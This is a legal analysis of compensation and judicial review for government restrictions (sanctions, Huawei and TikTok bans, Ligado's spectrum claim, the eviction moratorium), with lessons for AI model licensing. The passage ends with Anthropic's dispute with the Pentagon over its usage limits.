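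Britain mostly responded by changing the law. In January 2010 its Supreme Court cancelled the government's orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, because ministers had made them without clear authority from Parliament. Parliament passed a temporary law within about two weeks. In 2022, when ministers wanted to list Russians quickly, Parliament restricted damages for wrongful listings to cases of bad faith and let ministers cap the amount. Bank Mellat's claim had shown how expensive a single listing could become, and the new limits made a similar claim much harder to win.

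None of this seems to have reduced the number of listings. The US Treasury counted 9,421 sanctioned parties in a 2021 review, up from 912 in 2000. The EU has listed more than 2,000 people and organisations over Russia's actions in Ukraine, all of them after it lost the second Kadi case. Officials probably abandoned some listings because their only evidence was secret, and these totals cannot show how many. But the wars and crises that prompted new sanctions affected the numbers far more than the courts did.

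## Telecoms: bans on Chinese equipment, and the TikTok law

Governments impose sanctions to hurt the party they name, but a ban on Chinese telecoms equipment also hurts domestic phone companies, which have to remove equipment they bought lawfully. Most of these bans target Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of network equipment. Western security agencies fear that Beijing could order Huawei to spy through its equipment or switch it off. Huawei denies spying for the Chinese state. Replacing a network is expensive, and governments have divided the cost in very different ways.

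| Restriction | Claim against the state | Who has borne the cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States: no federal money for Huawei equipment | Huawei sued to cancel the rules and lost | Congress provided nearly $5 billion for small carriers |
| Denmark: one operator must remove its Huawei equipment | The operator won 80 million kroner, and the state appealed | The operator, with part of the loss to come from the state if the ruling stands |
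| Sweden: no Huawei equipment in 5G networks | Huawei brought a treaty claim | Huawei and the operators, unless the tribunal makes Sweden pay |
| United States: TikTok's owner must sell or leave | TikTok sued to cancel the law and lost | The owner, which had to sell under pressure |

### Huawei's suits in America

In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies, in the annual defence law for 2019, from buying equipment made by Huawei or its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, and from signing contracts with companies that used it. Huawei sued in March 2019 in Texas, where its American subsidiary had its headquarters. It mainly argued that the law violated the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular party without a trial. Huawei complained that Congress had singled it out by name and given it no chance to answer the accusations.

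Judge Amos Mazzant ruled against Huawei in February 2020. A law can name a company without punishing it. Judges ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments such as banishment, whether it serves some other purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish. Mazzant found that Congress wanted to protect federal networks, and that Huawei could still sell to everyone else. Nobody has a constitutional right to government contracts. The D.C. Circuit had used much the same reasoning in 2018 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company that Congress had also barred by name from federal computers.

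Huawei's other suit was about subsidies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees a fund of about $8 billion a year that supports phone and internet service in rural areas, schools and libraries. In November 2019 the FCC barred recipients from spending this money on equipment from any company it designated a security threat, starting with Huawei and ZTE. Huawei argued that a communications regulator had no authority to judge matters of national security.

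The federal appeals court for Texas upheld the rule in June 2021. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote that the court would have set it aside if the FCC had been acting as a "junior-varsity" State Department. But Congress had told the FCC to run the subsidies in the public interest, and he thought the agency could reasonably count network security as part of that. The FCC had also taken advice from agencies that specialise in security. Duncan relied partly on the deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in 2024, but the rule would probably survive today because Congress wrote a similar ban into law in March 2020.

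Neither suit asked for compensation, and a takings claim would have failed because Huawei had lost future sales, which American law does not treat as property, and the government had taken none of its equipment.

Two Chinese makers of security cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, later had slightly more success in court. The FCC had stopped approving their new products for several uses, including the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the restriction and left both companies on the list, but it found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure too broad and told the agency to narrow it.

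### The fund for small carriers

The American carriers that used Huawei equipment were mostly small rural ones that had chosen it because it was cheap. The large national carriers had mostly avoided it, partly because officials had pressed them to. When the FCC ordered subsidised carriers to remove the listed equipment in December 2020, it made the order conditional on Congress funding replacements. Congress provided $1.9 billion that month, for carriers with up to 10 million customers.

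The carriers applied for about $5.6 billion. After checking their figures, the FCC put the cost at $4.98 billion, which left the fund $3.08 billion short. In July 2022 it offered carriers with priority about 40 cents for each dollar of approved costs. Some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress did not close the gap until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion and repay it from an auction of radio frequencies.

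Congress paid the carriers because rural customers would otherwise have lost their phone service. No court had ordered it to pay, and the carriers had no promising takings claim, since they had to remove the equipment only as a condition of accepting a subsidy. In theory, they could have kept the equipment by giving up the subsidy.

The fund also slowed the restriction. Nearly five years passed between the 2020 law and full funding, and equipment that officials called a threat to national security stayed in use for much of that time. An AI restriction could face the same delay if hospitals or local governments had built the banned model into their software and could not afford to replace it.

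### Denmark's compensation clause

TDC, the largest Danish phone company, signed a contract with Huawei in the spring of 2011 and presented it as the start of a strategic partnership. Danish authorities warned the company over the following years (Høberg 2026, *Lukkede kinesere ind i det allerhelligste*). TDC NET, which runs the network, used the Huawei equipment to send many signals through one optical fibre at once, each on its own wavelength of light, and signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2020.

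Denmark passed a law on the security of telecoms suppliers in 2021. The defence minister's bill, *Forslag til Lov om leverandørsikkerhed i den kritiske teleinfrastruktur* (Folketinget, 2021), let the Centre for Cybersecurity forbid an operator to sign or keep a contract for critical equipment if it threatened the security of the state. The centre first had to consider milder measures. If an operator disobeyed, the centre could remove members of its management.

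The bill gave operators some protection against later bans. If the centre had reviewed a contract and allowed it, it could ban the contract only if something about the supplier had since changed, such as its owner or the law in its home country. American export law gives developers no such protection.

Operators could sue, but secret evidence would go to a special advocate, a lawyer whom the court appoints to represent the company in closed hearings. After seeing that evidence, the advocate may no longer discuss the case with the company. The judges can therefore hear a lawyer argue against the state's secret evidence, whereas American courts reviewing sanctions have no such advocate.

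The ministry also thought about the cost. The Danish constitution allows expropriation only for the public good, under a statute and with full compensation. The bill therefore promised full compensation whenever a ban amounted to expropriation, and Retsinformation, Denmark's official database of laws, shows the same promise in section 4 of the final Act. Whether a ban is an expropriation depends on an overall judgment. Danish courts consider, among other things:

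- the purpose of the measure;
- whether it applies generally or hits only a few parties;
- how severe it is;
- whether it affects a right that somebody already has or only a future one;
- whether it transfers the right to someone else or merely destroys it.

The ministry expected the security purpose of a ban to weigh against a finding of expropriation. It conceded that a ban on a specific contract could still be severe enough to count as expropriation, and it called the possible cost to the state highly uncertain. It said bans would be rare.

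### The ruling for TDC NET

In 2023 the centre ordered TDC NET to remove all Huawei equipment from its fibre network. The deadline was the end of 2026, according to the consultancy Strand Consult. TDC NET replaced the equipment and sued the state for 195 million kroner plus interest, arguing that the order was unlawful or, if lawful, an expropriation. An American company could not easily have pursued both arguments at once.

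The state's lawyers disputed both points. They argued, among other things, that it was already clear that Huawei had spied on TDC when TDC chose to extend its deal, according to B.T.'s *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026). This was the state's best argument on compensation, since a company that knowingly renews a risky contract has less reason to expect the state to cover the loss.

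On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen held that the order was lawful but was an expropriation, and awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner plus interest. The court reasoned that TDC NET had built and maintained the network in good faith since 2011, that the ban in practice forced it to replace the whole network, and that the order targeted one company and "went beyond ordinary regulation" (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The court also made the state pay most of the legal costs.

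The Danish judges measured the company's good faith from 2011 because they looked at when it built the network, long before anyone had passed a law against Huawei. If they had measured it from the 2020 agreement, the warnings and the alleged spying would have counted heavily against the company. An American court did something similar to Chris Paradissiotis over his share options.

The ruling is more generous than German law, which gave the nuclear companies no automatic right to full compensation because nobody had acquired their property. Nobody acquired TDC NET's old equipment either, but acquisition is only one of several considerations in Denmark, so the court could find an expropriation without it.

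TDC NET got about 41 percent of what it asked for. The court set the lower figure because it found the company's calculation too uncertain, not because it thought the company deserved only part of its loss. Some uncertainty is hard to avoid in such cases, because an operator would eventually have had to replace a network installed in 2011, and the state should pay only for the replacement coming early. The problem would be much worse for a developer claiming the lost value of an AI model, since nobody knows how long the model would have kept its customers.

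The state appealed two weeks later. B.T.'s *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret* (2026) reports that the agency now responsible wants the Danish Supreme Court to decide whether the order was an expropriation at all. *Huawei-sag fortsætter* (Jacobsen, 2026) reports that TDC NET was considering its own appeal over the amount.

The appeal matters beyond this one network. The 2021 Act at first covered only contracts signed on or after 7 December 2020, the day the government sent the draft out for comment. Since 1 January 2026 it has also covered older contracts, so the centre can now order operators to remove equipment they bought long before the law existed. If the Supreme Court upholds the ruling, the state will probably have to compensate operators for each such order. The Danish Chamber of Commerce, which joined the case on TDC NET's side, wanted to know who pays when the state suddenly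 bans equipment it used to accept.

Eighty million kroner is about $12 million, which a defence ministry can easily afford if it thinks a network is open to Chinese spies. The ruling seems more likely to affect how Denmark designs its next ban. A ministry that wants to avoid paying compensation has a reason to regulate all operators at once and give them years to replace equipment as it wears out.

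### Who pays under EU law

The European Union may soon make that kind of general ban common. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require mobile operators in all member states to remove key components from high-risk suppliers within three years of the EU listing those suppliers. An operator that challenged such a rule could not argue that the state had singled it out, and the three-year deadline would reduce its loss.

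A dispute over Huawei equipment in Estonia will help settle what EU law requires when a member state imposes a ban on its own. Estonian judges asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether such restrictions are a purely national matter. The Danish government followed the case closely. MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026) reports that Denmark's Ministry for Public Safety said the case could affect Danish telecoms law.

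In March 2026 one of the court's advocates general, who advise the judges before they rule, published an opinion on the case. According to Bertuzzi's *EU states can ban riskiest telecom vendors under conditions, legal opinion says* (2026), the opinion would let governments exclude high-risk suppliers if the measures are proportionate and rest on specific assessments. Companies would be entitled to compensation only where the burden on them was disproportionate. The opinion does not bind the court. Even if the judges follow it, Denmark's constitution could require more, because EU law would only set a minimum.

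The condition about specific assessments may matter more to regulators than the one about money. A government that banned every product from one country on general suspicion would struggle to defend the ban in court, and would have a stronger case if it had examined the supplier, the equipment and its place in the network. Much the same would presumably apply to a member state that banned a foreign AI model.

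### Sweden's ban and Huawei's treaty claim

Sweden attached its ban to new permits. Operators need a permit to use the radio frequencies for 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, and Swedish law lets the authorities refuse a permit or add conditions to it to protect national security. On 20 October 2020, before an auction of 5G frequencies, the telecoms regulator announced that winners could not use equipment from Huawei or ZTE in the central functions of their networks. According to the Danish bill, winners also had until 1 January 2025 to replace existing 3G and 4G components that would serve the new network.

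An operator that disliked the condition could bid less or not bid, so this method rarely leads to compensation for operators. Their position resembles that of the owners of the Barnwell reprocessing plant, who never had the licence they needed. The Swedish condition went further, since it applied to equipment that was already installed.

Huawei went to the Swedish courts, and one suspended the conditions in November 2020. A higher court lifted the suspension in December, and the auction went ahead the next month. In June 2021 the administrative court in Stockholm upheld the ban. Judge Ulrika Melin said that only the security police and the military together had a full picture of the threats to Sweden, according to The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban*. Huawei replied that the ruling rested on assumptions and that nobody had shown any wrongdoing. An appeals court also upheld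 the ban in 2022.

Huawei could also bring a claim under the 1982 investment treaty between Sweden and China. It requested arbitration in January 2022, according to the International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden*. The case went to the World Bank's arbitration centre, where Sweden's state power company, Vattenfall, had claimed billions from Germany. Sweden cannot raise the EU-law objection that Germany used against Vattenfall, because Huawei is a Chinese company. Swedish public television put Huawei's initial claim at 5.2 billion kronor, then about $550 million.

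Huawei's central complaint is discrimination. In a statement quoted in Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban*, it accused Sweden of excluding it from 5G and so harming its investment in the country. Some facts support the complaint. Sweden named two Chinese companies, and the ban clearly benefited Ericsson, a Swedish manufacturer. Swedish operators had used Huawei equipment for years with the authorities' knowledge, and the regulator announced the ban only weeks before the planned auction. But Ericsson's chief executive publicly opposed the ban because he feared Chinese retaliation, which makes it hard to portray the ban as disguised protection for the company.

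Sweden can argue that the tribunal has no power over the dispute, for instance because Huawei mainly sold goods to Swedish operators, and selling goods is not investing. It asked the tribunal to decide its preliminary objections first. A win at that stage would have spared it a full hearing. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reports that the tribunal refused because the objections were too closely tied to the rest of the case.

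Sweden can also defend the ban itself as good-faith safety regulation. It never promised that Huawei could supply future networks, and it seized nothing, since the equipment belonged to the operators. But the 1982 treaty appears to have no exemption for measures that protect essential security, which many newer treaties include. Without one, the tribunal has to weigh the security reasons when deciding whether Sweden treated Huawei fairly, and it may want evidence for them, whereas the Swedish courts trusted the security services.

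Even where a treaty has such a clause, its wording can decide the case. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave a start-up called Devas the use of capacity on two government satellites, saying it needed the frequencies for the armed forces and other public services. Investors from Mauritius and Germany brought separate claims. The tribunal hearing the Mauritian claim held in 2016 that military needs covered 60 percent of the frequencies, and that India owed compensation for the rest. The tribunal hearing the German claim held in 2017 that the security defence failed altogether. The German treaty protected only measures that were necessary for security, while the Mauritian treaty was worded more loosely.

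The European Commission also applied to the tribunal in the Swedish case in April 2024, as ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024) shows. It had been urging member states since 2020 to restrict high-risk suppliers, so an award against Sweden would be awkward for its policy. The tribunal heard the case from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). No award has become public.

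If Huawei wins, Sweden will owe money but can keep the ban. The deadline for removing the old equipment passed four weeks after the hearing ended. The claim could still influence other governments, especially small ones with Chinese investors and old treaties. It also shows a weakness in Sweden's approach, because putting a ban into permit conditions protects the state against claims by the companies that need the permits but not against claims by their foreign suppliers.

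### TikTok's takings claim

In August 2020 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban Americans from dealing with TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban that autumn because the Act does not let a President restrict the exchange of "information or informational materials". A judge in California blocked a similar order against the Chinese messaging app WeChat after its users sued, arguing that the order violated their freedom of speech. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. The same exception would apply if a President tried to use the Act against a foreign AI model, because a chatbot's answers are also information.

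Congress then passed its own law in April 2024, making it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. Companies that broke the law risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on Americans and to secretly influence what they saw.

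TikTok, ByteDance and a group of TikTok creators asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the law. Besides their free-speech claims, the companies argued that the law took their property without compensation. They said a sale was impossible in practice, partly because China would not allow the export of the algorithm that chooses videos for users, so the law would shut down the American business completely. They relied on the rule that a law automatically counts as a taking if it deprives owners of all economic use of their property.

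In December 2024 the court rejected this because the law left ByteDance several options short of a total loss, such as selling the American business or spinning off TikTok worldwide. The main obstacle to a sale was China's export rules, and Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that the US government was not responsible for those. The court did not have to decide whether the automatic rule applies to businesses as well as land.

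This reasoning helps a government that wants a foreign product out of its market. If the law allows a sale, the owner has not lost everything, even if its home government blocks the sale. The owner would then have to show a taking under the Penn Central factors, where the security purpose and the sale price both weigh against it. It would also have to seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, whereas TikTok wanted the law struck down.

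The same logic would not justify ordering a domestic developer to withdraw a model outright. A forced sale makes sense when the danger comes from the owner, but a model that helps people build weapons is just as dangerous under new ownership.

### The Supreme Court's narrower ruling

The Supreme Court considered only the free-speech question. It heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled unanimously against TikTok a week later. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. They found that preventing China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans was an important interest and that the law burdened speech no more than necessary.

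The Supreme Court did not rely on the government's argument about secret influence, which is harder to reconcile with the First Amendment because it concerns what people see. The D.C. Circuit had accepted both that argument and the one about data collection. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that the Court was right not to endorse the influence argument. Justice Sotomayor thought the Court should have held outright that the law restricted speech.

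The ruling would support a ban on a Chinese chatbot that runs on Chinese servers, since people type personal and commercial secrets into it. It gives much less support to a ban on downloadable model weights, because a company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers sends nothing to China. The government would have to justify that ban by the model's output or behavior. The argument about data going to China does not apply to American developers.

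Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, the 2024 law covers only services with more than a million monthly users where people can see content that others have made. A chatbot whose conversations are private probably falls outside it, so Congress would have to write a new law for AI.

### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban. On his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump postponed enforcement four more times, for a total delay of a year.

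Apple and Google at first kept TikTok out of their app stores because the fines could have ruined them. They restored it in mid-February, after the Attorney General assured them in writing that they faced no liability. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the law, so there was no obvious plaintiff to seek its enforcement in court. Courts can rarely make a President apply a restriction, even though they can cancel one. TikTok got most of what it had sued for, despite losing in the Supreme Court.

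The threat eventually led to a sale. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American app to a new company in which the software firm Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats a business as foreign-controlled. It also licenses its algorithm to the new company, although the law requires a qualifying sale to end cooperation on the algorithm. The President decides whether a sale qualifies.

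Vice President Vance had valued the new company at about $14 billion, far below many earlier estimates. If those estimates were right, ByteDance bore much of the cost of the restriction through the low price, without compensation from the Treasury.

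## Ligado's blocked radio network and the pandemic eviction ban

TikTok and its owner raised compensation only as a reason for a court to strike down the law. The satellite company Ligado Networks and a group of American landlords sued for payment instead. Their cases raise two questions that would also come up if a government withdrew permission to release an AI model: whether the permission was the company's property, and whether the government has to pay for an order it had no power to make.

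### How a radio licence came to be worth $39 billion

Ligado has a licence for satellite services on frequencies close to those of GPS. From 2003 it also sought permission to use them for a network of masts on the ground, which phone companies could have used for 5G. The FCC agreed in April 2020, overriding a Commerce Department agency that represents the Defense Department and others in disputes over frequencies. That agency feared the masts would disrupt GPS receivers. Among other conditions, the FCC required Ligado to cooperate with any government agency whose GPS devices its network might affect. In January 2021 Congress passed a law that, according to Ligado Networks' *Ligado Takings Complaint*, in effect stopped any company that did business with the Defense Department from working with Ligado on the ground network.

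The network never opened, and Ligado sued in October 2023. It alleges that the worry about GPS was a pretext and that the Defense Department runs undisclosed systems that depend on Ligado's frequencies. It also alleges that officials told the company the department needed all of those frequencies permanently. No court has tested these allegations.

Ligado's claim is large because an owner who proves a taking gets the market value of what the government took, which can be far more than the owner spent on it. Ligado raised about $4 billion after the 2020 decision, but it cites outside valuations of up to $39 billion for its ground rights. It also says it could have leased the frequencies to phone companies for more than $1 billion a year.

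These figures look high. The satellite broadcaster Dish recently sold $40 billion worth of licences to AT&T and SpaceX, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. Dish sold roughly 100 megahertz and Ligado's ground rights cover 30, so Ligado is asking for more than three times as much per megahertz. Frequencies differ in value, but a buyer in 2020 would surely have wanted a discount for rights that depended on the cooperation of a hostile Pentagon. A market price already reflects the rent a buyer expects to collect, so a court that awarded both the full value of the rights and the lost lease income for the same years would probably compensate Ligado twice.

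An AI developer could claim a similar amount even if its product had earned little before the government stopped it, because the market value of a leading model depends on the revenue investors expect from it. The size of the claim would not indicate how likely it is to succeed.

### The ruling of March 2026, issue by issue

The Court of Federal Claims let most of the case go ahead in November 2024, and the government appealed before trial. On 9 March 2026, the Federal Circuit decided two of the four issues and sent the other two back (*Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, Judge Taranto, 2026).

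| Issue | Court of Federal Claims, 2024 | Federal Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Court of Federal Claims hear the case? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agencies' conduct count as a taking if it was unlawful? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the licence property that other agencies must respect? | It can be | Sent back |
| Does military use of the frequencies amount to a physical taking? | Possibly | Sent back |
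| Was the 2021 law itself a taking? | No | Not part of the appeal |

The government's argument on jurisdiction relied on earlier rulings against licence holders who had sued for money over FCC decisions. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear such suits because Congress has created a separate way to appeal those decisions. Taranto held that Ligado's case was different because the company accepted its FCC licence with every condition and complained only about what the other departments did afterwards.

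The government also argued that Ligado's claim failed because the company accused the departments of acting unlawfully, and an unauthorised act is not a taking. Taranto answered that the claim did not depend on any illegality. Applying a test from the landlords' case, he found that officials responsible for defence and radio policy had plainly acted within the general scope of their duties.

The most important issue was whether the licence is property. In 1940 the Supreme Court wrote that nobody gets "anything in the nature of a property right" from a broadcasting licence. Ligado argues that this only prevents a claim against the FCC, which can change or revoke a licence. The Pentagon has no such power, so in Ligado's view it must respect the licence as anyone else would. The lower court had accepted this argument, but Taranto thought both sides' arguments were too general, and he listed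 points for them to examine.

Several of these points should worry Ligado:

- The company repeatedly calls its rights exclusive, but the FCC's 2020 order never promised that it would be the only user. Federal tables list the frequencies as shared between government and private users.
- The President assigns frequencies to government stations, so the FCC may have had no power to keep the Pentagon off them.
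- The right to keep others out is a basic part of ownership. Ligado seems to have no way to sue a federal agency that uses its frequencies, whereas the holder of a patent can sue an infringer.
- Under the Communications Act of 1934, a licence creates no right "beyond the terms, conditions, and periods of the license".

Taranto also mentioned points in Ligado's favour, such as the government's interest in encouraging companies to invest in frequencies and the weight the FCC gives to existing holders when renewing licences. He asked whether such expectations can become property even if no statute promises them.

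Ligado's complaint about the departments' refusal to cooperate looks weaker than its complaint about military use. The FCC made the right to start service depend on cooperation that it did not order the departments to give, so Ligado may not have owned that right yet when they refused. At the hearing, Ligado's lawyers said it had since met every cooperation condition but one, which affects only a third of its frequencies. If that is true, military use is the main obstacle on the other two-thirds.

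Taranto put off deciding whether there was a physical taking until the lower court decides what, if anything, Ligado owns. The company compares itself to a farmer whose chicken business failed in the 1940s because military aircraft flew low over his land. The Supreme Court found that he was entitled to payment. If the comparison holds, Ligado avoids the three-factor balancing test that most companies fail. The judges issued the ruling as nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts.

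### Talk of a settlement and a larger claim

In July, Groz (2026) wrote in *Top Defense Official Could Reap Windfall From DOD Settlement* that the Pentagon was rumoured to be close to settling. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, founded Cerberus, an investment firm that backs Ligado, and, according to Groz, still has a stake in it. A settlement would leave the property question open.

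Ligado is also trying to emerge from bankruptcy with $550 million from AST SpaceMobile, which would use the frequencies for satellite phone service. Airlines and rival satellite users told the FCC in August that this service would make a ground network impossible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don't Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal* (2026). Ligado had said in a July letter that it would keep its ground rights in case it could use them one day. If the airlines are right, the government could argue that Ligado gave up the network, at least from the date of the deal.

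The parties had not settled by 18 September, when Ligado filed a new complaint and raised its claim to $50 billion (Neenan 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). On 28 October the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a licence carries no property rights, so the government owes nothing for occupying the frequencies (Neenan 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*).

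### The eviction ban

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords across the United States from evicting tenants who could not pay because of hardship, reasoning that evictions would spread COVID-19. Tenants still owed the rent. The agency relied on a 1944 public health statute and renewed the order several times.

One group of landlords sued to have the order cancelled. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the order take effect, because the landlords were "virtually certain to succeed" in showing that the agency had exceeded its powers. By then the ban had been in force for nearly a year.

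Another group of landlords had sued for compensation a month earlier. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in 2022 because, under established law, a taking requires an authorised act, and the Supreme Court had just indicated that the eviction ban was unauthorised. The other landlords' successful argument against the ban therefore seemed to have defeated this group's claim for compensation.

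The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in August 2024. Judge Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, assumed that the agency had no power to ban evictions, but explained that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" in takings law. Courts ask whether the government should be responsible for what its officials did, much as an employer is responsible for its staff. Prost cited an 1888 Supreme Court case in which Congress had let the War Secretary take land inside a surveyed area for a dam, and an owner said the Secretary had taken land outside it. The Court held that the government would have to pay for that land too. She also cited a ruling for ranch owners whose land the military had littered with shells and fuel tanks from a nearby gunnery range.

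Her test has two steps:

1. Officials who act within the general scope of their duties, for example by applying a statute in good faith but reading it too broadly, normally bind the government. If they act outside that scope, the owner needs to show that Congress approved.
2. Even within that scope, there is no claim if Congress has explicitly forbidden the act or made clear that it did not want the government to be liable.

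The agency's job is to protect the public from infectious disease, and Congress had not forbidden an eviction ban and had even extended this one by a month. The majority then held that the landlords had alleged a physical taking, because the order made them keep housing tenants they were entitled to evict.

Judge Timothy Dyk dissented. He argued that only Congress can commit public money, so officials who exceed the powers it gave them cannot make the Treasury liable for compensation. He thought the proper remedy for an unlawful order was an injunction. He estimated that the claims could exceed $50 billion. His concern about who controls spending is serious, but an injunction was a weak remedy for the eviction ban. It came after nearly a year and did nothing for the rent that landlords had already lost. His view would also let the government defend itself against a compensation claim by proving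 that its own order was unlawful.

The full court refused to rehear the case in June 2025 by seven votes to three. One of the seven, Judge Raymond Chen, considered the dissent's view reasonable and wrote that "only the Supreme Court can provide the needed clarity" (Bisnow). The Justice Department let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass in November 2025. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, written for the landlords' trade association, treats this as a final victory and expects the two sides to agree on a payment formula. That overstates the result, because the Federal Circuit decided only that the complaint, if true, described a taking. The landlords still have to prove their case and their losses. Congress also gave more than $46 billion in rent assistance, most of it meant to reach landlords, and the government will presumably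 want to deduct what they received.

Other courts have been less receptive to similar claims. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit over eviction bans imposed by Washington State and several cities. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports the judge's view that landlord-tenant rules generally are not physical takings.

After the ruling, a technology company can prove that an agency had no power to halt its AI model without automatically losing its claim for compensation, as long as the officials were doing their ordinary work and misread their statute in good faith. The larger obstacle remains. The landlords could claim a physical taking because other people were living in their property, but nobody occupies a model that the government has taken offline, so its developer would still face the three-factor test.

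Oddly, the exception for explicit prohibitions could also deny a developer payment because the order against it was clearly illegal. The emergency powers Act central to the sanctions cases bars the President from restricting the exchange of information. If he used the Act to block a foreign chatbot and a court held that this violated the bar, the developer would probably have no claim to payment.

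### What a licence for AI models would have to say

Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence before they released powerful models, and wanted to be able to withdraw a licence without paying for it. Ligado's case shows which gaps a company would try to exploit, and the statute could close most of them:

- *No property right against any part of the government.* The Communications Act left Ligado room to argue that its licence binds departments other than the FCC. A statute on grazing permits for federal land is blunter, since a permit creates no "right, title, interest, or estate" in the land. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that ranchers could not get compensation for value that came from such permits.
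- *A short, fixed term with no preference at renewal.* This would make it harder to argue that years of routine renewal had created a protected expectation.
- *Withdrawal without fault.* The FCC can revoke a licence if it learns of facts that would have led it to refuse one in the first place. An AI regulator needs the same power for dangers that researchers discover only after release.
- *One agency for all objections.* Ligado's argument works because departments other than the licensing agency blocked the network. If the Pentagon or the Commerce Department had to take its concerns to the AI regulator, the company would be disputing a licensing decision. It would then have to use whatever appeal the statute provided, and the Court of Federal Claims would probably refuse to hear it.

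The grazing and broadcasting cases are only a partial guide to AI licensing, because the government owned the land and has controlled the airwaves for about a century. Ligado had no right to transmit from the ground until the FCC gave it one, whereas an AI developer owns its computers and trade secrets before it applies for a licence. Taranto noted the same difference when he discussed two precedents that Ligado relied on, one involving a paper mill with water rights under state law and the other a company with uranium leases from the Navajo Nation. The uranium company won in 1990 after the Interior Department refused to approve its mining plan until the tribe consented. Declaring that a licence is not property would therefore address only part of a developer's claim, because the developer could still argue that withdrawing the licence had destroyed the value of its model.

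The licence terms would still help the government defend against claims from developers that invested after the statute passed, as licensing did when the owners of the Barnwell reprocessing plant sued. Developers with models already on the market would have a better case, though Congress could reduce the risk of their claims succeeding by giving them time to adjust.

A licence clause is unlikely to protect the government from having to pay compensation if it seizes a model or keeps using it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop under a marketing scheme without paying for it. The Court rejected the argument that farmers had accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins, because selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand a waiver of constitutional rights. The same is probably true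 of selling software. If the government took a model off the market while its own agencies ran copies of the weights, it would be doing much the same thing that Ligado accuses the Pentagon of doing.

Terms this strict could also discourage investors. The trade group USTelecom supported Ligado for this reason, warning that billions of dollars of private investment could be at risk if licences are not property (Ligado Networks' *Ligado Brief and USTelecom Amicus Brief Highlight Industry Wide Stakes* (2025)).

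Congress would also have to decide what happens when the regulator goes too far. It could state that the statute authorises no taking of property. Under the landlords' ruling, the Treasury would then probably owe nothing for an excessive order, and the developer would have to ask a court to cancel it. Or Congress could create a compensation procedure, as Musser recommends for AI laws generally. The restriction would then be more likely to survive a lawsuit, but the Treasury would have to pay. If a regulator withdraws a model because it is dangerous, the second option seems better, since the first saves the Treasury money by letting the model back on the market.

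## Anthropic and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, penalising the company for refusing to lift limits it had placed on the use of its models. The designation was not a safety rule, but the dispute shows how American courts treat a sudden security measure against an AI company. Two courts reviewed largely the same facts and reached opposite results. Unlike Ligado and the landlords, Anthropic did not ask for compensation in either suit.

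### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

The American military has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a special version called Claude Gov and a looser usage policy than commercial customers had. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing it.

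In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the policy with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

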